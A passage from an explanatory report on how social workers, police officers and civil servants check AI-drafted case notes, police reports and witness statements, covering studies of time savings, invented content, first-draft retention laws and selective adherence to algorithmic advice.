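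Unions' views on how to share the gains are also unclear. The British Medical Association representatives who criticised the NHS rollout objected to untested products, not to job losses or higher workloads. A doctors' union that wanted its members to keep some of the saved time could ask employers to count checking AI output as scheduled work. Secretaries and scribes would need other protections, such as retraining or a guarantee of other work.

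## Do social workers, police officers and other public servants respond in the same way?

Social workers and police officers respond to AI drafts much as clinicians do. Many want the tools. How carefully they check the drafts varies widely, and some errors get into the official record. But studies have not found that police officers save time, and the rules for some police drafts are stricter because those drafts can become evidence in court.

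### How social workers use and check the drafts

UK councils use AI transcription tools, which are much like AI scribes. They record a visit or meeting and draft a case note or an assessment. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 councils used one such tool in 2025, and that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support. The main evidence on how social workers review these drafts is a February 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research institute where Parker works. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used the tools.

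The social workers wanted to spend less time on paperwork, and most said the tools helped. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the results in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. These are estimates by people who already used the tools, so they may be too favourable.

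Many social care staff who could use an AI tool don't. Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, trained 1,100 staff but let them decide whether to use the tool. Nine or ten months into the rollout, about 300 used it regularly. The council's pilot reported savings of up to nine hours a week, far more than any trial of AI scribes has found. The council plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their time, which should be a better test of the time saved.

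Social workers disagree about what counts as a proper check. Some told the institute that they read the draft for two minutes, looked for glaring errors and pasted it into the record. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation that summarised the study, notes that some social workers did the quick checks under extreme time pressure.

The most serious error they described was invented content. One draft said that a client had shown signs of suicidal thinking, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed it. Other errors got through, and a social worker quoted in Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* had seen a child's file that contained wrong names and someone's talk about their cat. Irrelevant details can also crowd out what matters, as when a draft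 focused on pets or the weather instead of the parents' arguments that were distressing a child.

None of the social workers said that AI errors had got into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Some of the social workers interviewed have probably missed errors without knowing it, like the doctors who called flawed draft replies safe, though perhaps only careful people agreed to an interview.

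Social workers also edit for tone. One called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Others found the drafts too formal and academic. Tone matters more here than in most clinical notes, because people who grew up in care may later read their files to understand their childhood.

Nobody knows how common the errors are, because most councils measure hours saved rather than the quality of the record. Training is also uneven, and some social workers felt they hadn't had enough to benefit from the tools. The institute wants training to cover specific risks, such as invented content and bias, instead of general digital skills. Some councils ban the tools for statutory assessments and child protection, while others encourage staff to use them there if they review the draft. Some police forces don't allow AI recording in meetings that social workers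 attend, so a social worker may face different rules from one meeting to the next.

So far, social workers have mostly decided for themselves how to use the time they save. That could change, since one manager hoped staff could make two home visits a day instead of one. The Department for Education's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, based partly on 18 interviews, predicts that any saving will probably shorten social workers' week instead of giving families more time, because they already average 45 hours a week, more than their contracts require.

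People who use social care want someone to check the drafts. Meers, Leishman and Salter asked 1,127 carers in England to judge an invented assessment of someone's care needs. Each carer read one of three versions, assigned at random: the social worker took notes by hand, an AI tool took notes and the social worker checked the summary, or an AI tool took notes and no check was mentioned. Ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. The checked AI version scored higher than handwritten notes for transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The carers were told only that a check took place, so their support may depend on checks being more thorough than a two-minute read.

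### Police reports and witness statements

Draft One, a tool from the American body-camera company Axon, drafts a police report from the audio of an officer's camera. The officer enters basic details such as the type of crime, edits the draft and confirms that it is accurate. Axon advertised the tool with a police testimonial that it cut report-writing time by 82%. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told Proof News in *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* that he expected the tool to save some time but suspected the 82% figure was "flimsy" because it came from officers' own estimates.

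Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested whether the AI tool Draft One saves time for police in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use it and 43 to write reports as usual, then compared how long 755 reports took from opening to submission. They found no significant difference, but a few reports that took extremely long made the overall average very imprecise. When the researchers left out the slowest 5%, reports took about 47 minutes without AI and three minutes longer with it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly four minutes less to ten minutes more.

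This is incompatible with a saving of 82%, but a small saving is still possible. In an analysis that reduced the influence of very long reports without removing them, the interval ran from about 20% less time to 20% more. The trial could therefore have missed a saving as large as the 9.5% that doctors at UCLA got from Nabla. The trial is also over two years old. Draft One ran on GPT-4 at the time, and officers' training centered on a 17-minute video.

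This may be partly because the narrative is only one part of a police report. Officers also have to enter details of every person they spoke to and every item of property, and Draft One didn't do that for them. Many officers already use templates for common offences, so they had less to write in the first place.

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examines what officers thought after the trial. According to the National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026), officers and supervisors viewed the time savings favourably, although two randomised studies had found none. This closely resembles the response of the doctors who felt less exhausted with DAX but saved almost no time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also concluded that Draft One didn't save time. According to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*, their deputy chief pointed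 out that the software misses what an officer saw but didn't say, which is the same problem as the GP's silent chest examination.

In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a tool called ADA for statements by victims of domestic abuse. An officer interviews the victim by video, ADA drafts a statement in two or three minutes, and the officer corrects it before the victim reads and signs it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) estimated in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* that ADA added 18.5 minutes of work per incident, or 43 to 67 minutes per shift. The sample was small and officers were still helping to develop the first version, so a finished product might do much better. An officer with dyslexia reported a "huge" time saving, while experienced writers tended to spend longer on corrections.

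Some of ADA's errors were details that would sound normal in a witness statement. One draft described a man as tall and stocky with a known history of violence, although nothing in the interview supported this. The researchers compared another draft with an officer's own statement from the same interview. The officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand when she called 999. In ADA's draft, he took it from her and ended the call. If the wrong version reached court, the defence could use it to question her whole account.

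A later experiment by Adams et al. tested whether supervisors notice a difference in quality. They asked 92 supervisors, with an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports, to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which involved AI. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group that opposes AI police reports, 20 of the 80 involved AI. The supervisors rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, equivalent to falling from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. But they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%, and could tell them apart no better than chance.

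The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a strict correction for testing several ratings. The researchers also point out that all six of their estimates were unfavourable to AI, which would be unlikely by chance if the ratings were independent. The ratings probably weren't independent, since a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. They also measure how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how well it matched the camera footage.

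### Keeping the first draft

California was the first US state to require police to disclose when they use generative AI to draft reports, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The governor signed the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An AI-assisted report must name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of the report. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

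Police departments must also keep the first draft, defined as the initial text that AI alone produced, for as long as they keep the final report. They need an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage it drew on. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the first draft doesn't count as the officer's own statement. This seems fair, because otherwise a defence lawyer could treat an error the officer had corrected as a change of story.

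EFF, a digital rights group that supported the law, argues that the draft lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which the AI wrote. Like a hospital's edit log, a comparison of the draft with the final report can't show whether the officer read a sentence they left unchanged. But if the footage also survives, someone can check whether the sentence was true. Departments could use the same records to count how many errors their officers miss.

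Keeping drafts takes time. In Hertfordshire, if a case goes to court, the prosecution and defence must be able to see how the text changed. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect this to add at least three documents per case, which an officer has to list, redact and supply on request.

### Do officials follow advice that fits their prejudices?

Public servants also use software that gives advice, such as a score for how likely someone is to commit fraud. **Selective adherence** means following advice only when it fits one's prejudices. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands.

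In the first experiment, members of the public had to make a decision about teachers. They saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result was the same in the second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

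The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities investigating childcare benefits had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

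The lack of automation bias conflicts less with the medical experiments than it seems to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. People could follow both too readily and still show no difference, as doctors did when wrong advice was labelled as coming from either source.

These experiments used predictions, so they don't show how people check a written draft. But prejudice could affect those checks too. A social worker who already suspects a father of violence may find an invented history of violence believable and leave it in. Researchers could test this by planting the same false sentence in drafts about people from different backgrounds.

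### Who can catch the error, and who pays for it?

| | Clinician using an AI scribe | Social worker | Police officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the worker witness the event? | Was at the consultation | Heard the conversation, but often didn't see the events it was about | Sometimes for a report, rarely for a victim's statement |
| Can the person described see and correct the record? | Patients can often read it afterwards | People can ask for their file, sometimes years later | Victims read and sign their own statements, but suspects usually have to wait until there is a court case |
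| Is the first draft kept? | NHS organisations may delete the recording and transcript after sign-off | Probably varies by council | Yes in California, and Hertfordshire has to disclose earlier versions in court cases |
| Who bears the cost of an error? | The patient, though the employer usually pays any compensation | The child or family, and perhaps the social worker's career | The suspect or the victim, and the officer who vouched for the facts |

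All three can compare a draft with the conversation they remember. But only the victim in Hertfordshire could say whether the man took her phone or knocked it away, so having her sign the statement could be a better check than anything in most clinics. That check depends on her reading the statement closely, shortly after describing her abuse. ADA's statements were significantly harder to read than officers', and one included the word "insidious", which the victim had not said.

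Police errors may also be more likely to come to light eventually, because defence lawyers have a reason to look for them and, under rules like California's, the material they need to do so. But if a defendant pleads guilty early, the defence lawyer may never look. Finding a mistake in a victim's statement is also little help to her if it leads the prosecution to drop her case.

Children in social care seem to have the least protection from errors in their records. Those records often describe disputed events that the social worker did not see, and a young child can't check what an adult has written. Courts may use the records to decide where the child lives. By the time the child is old enough to ask for the file, the recording that could have shown an error may no longer exist.
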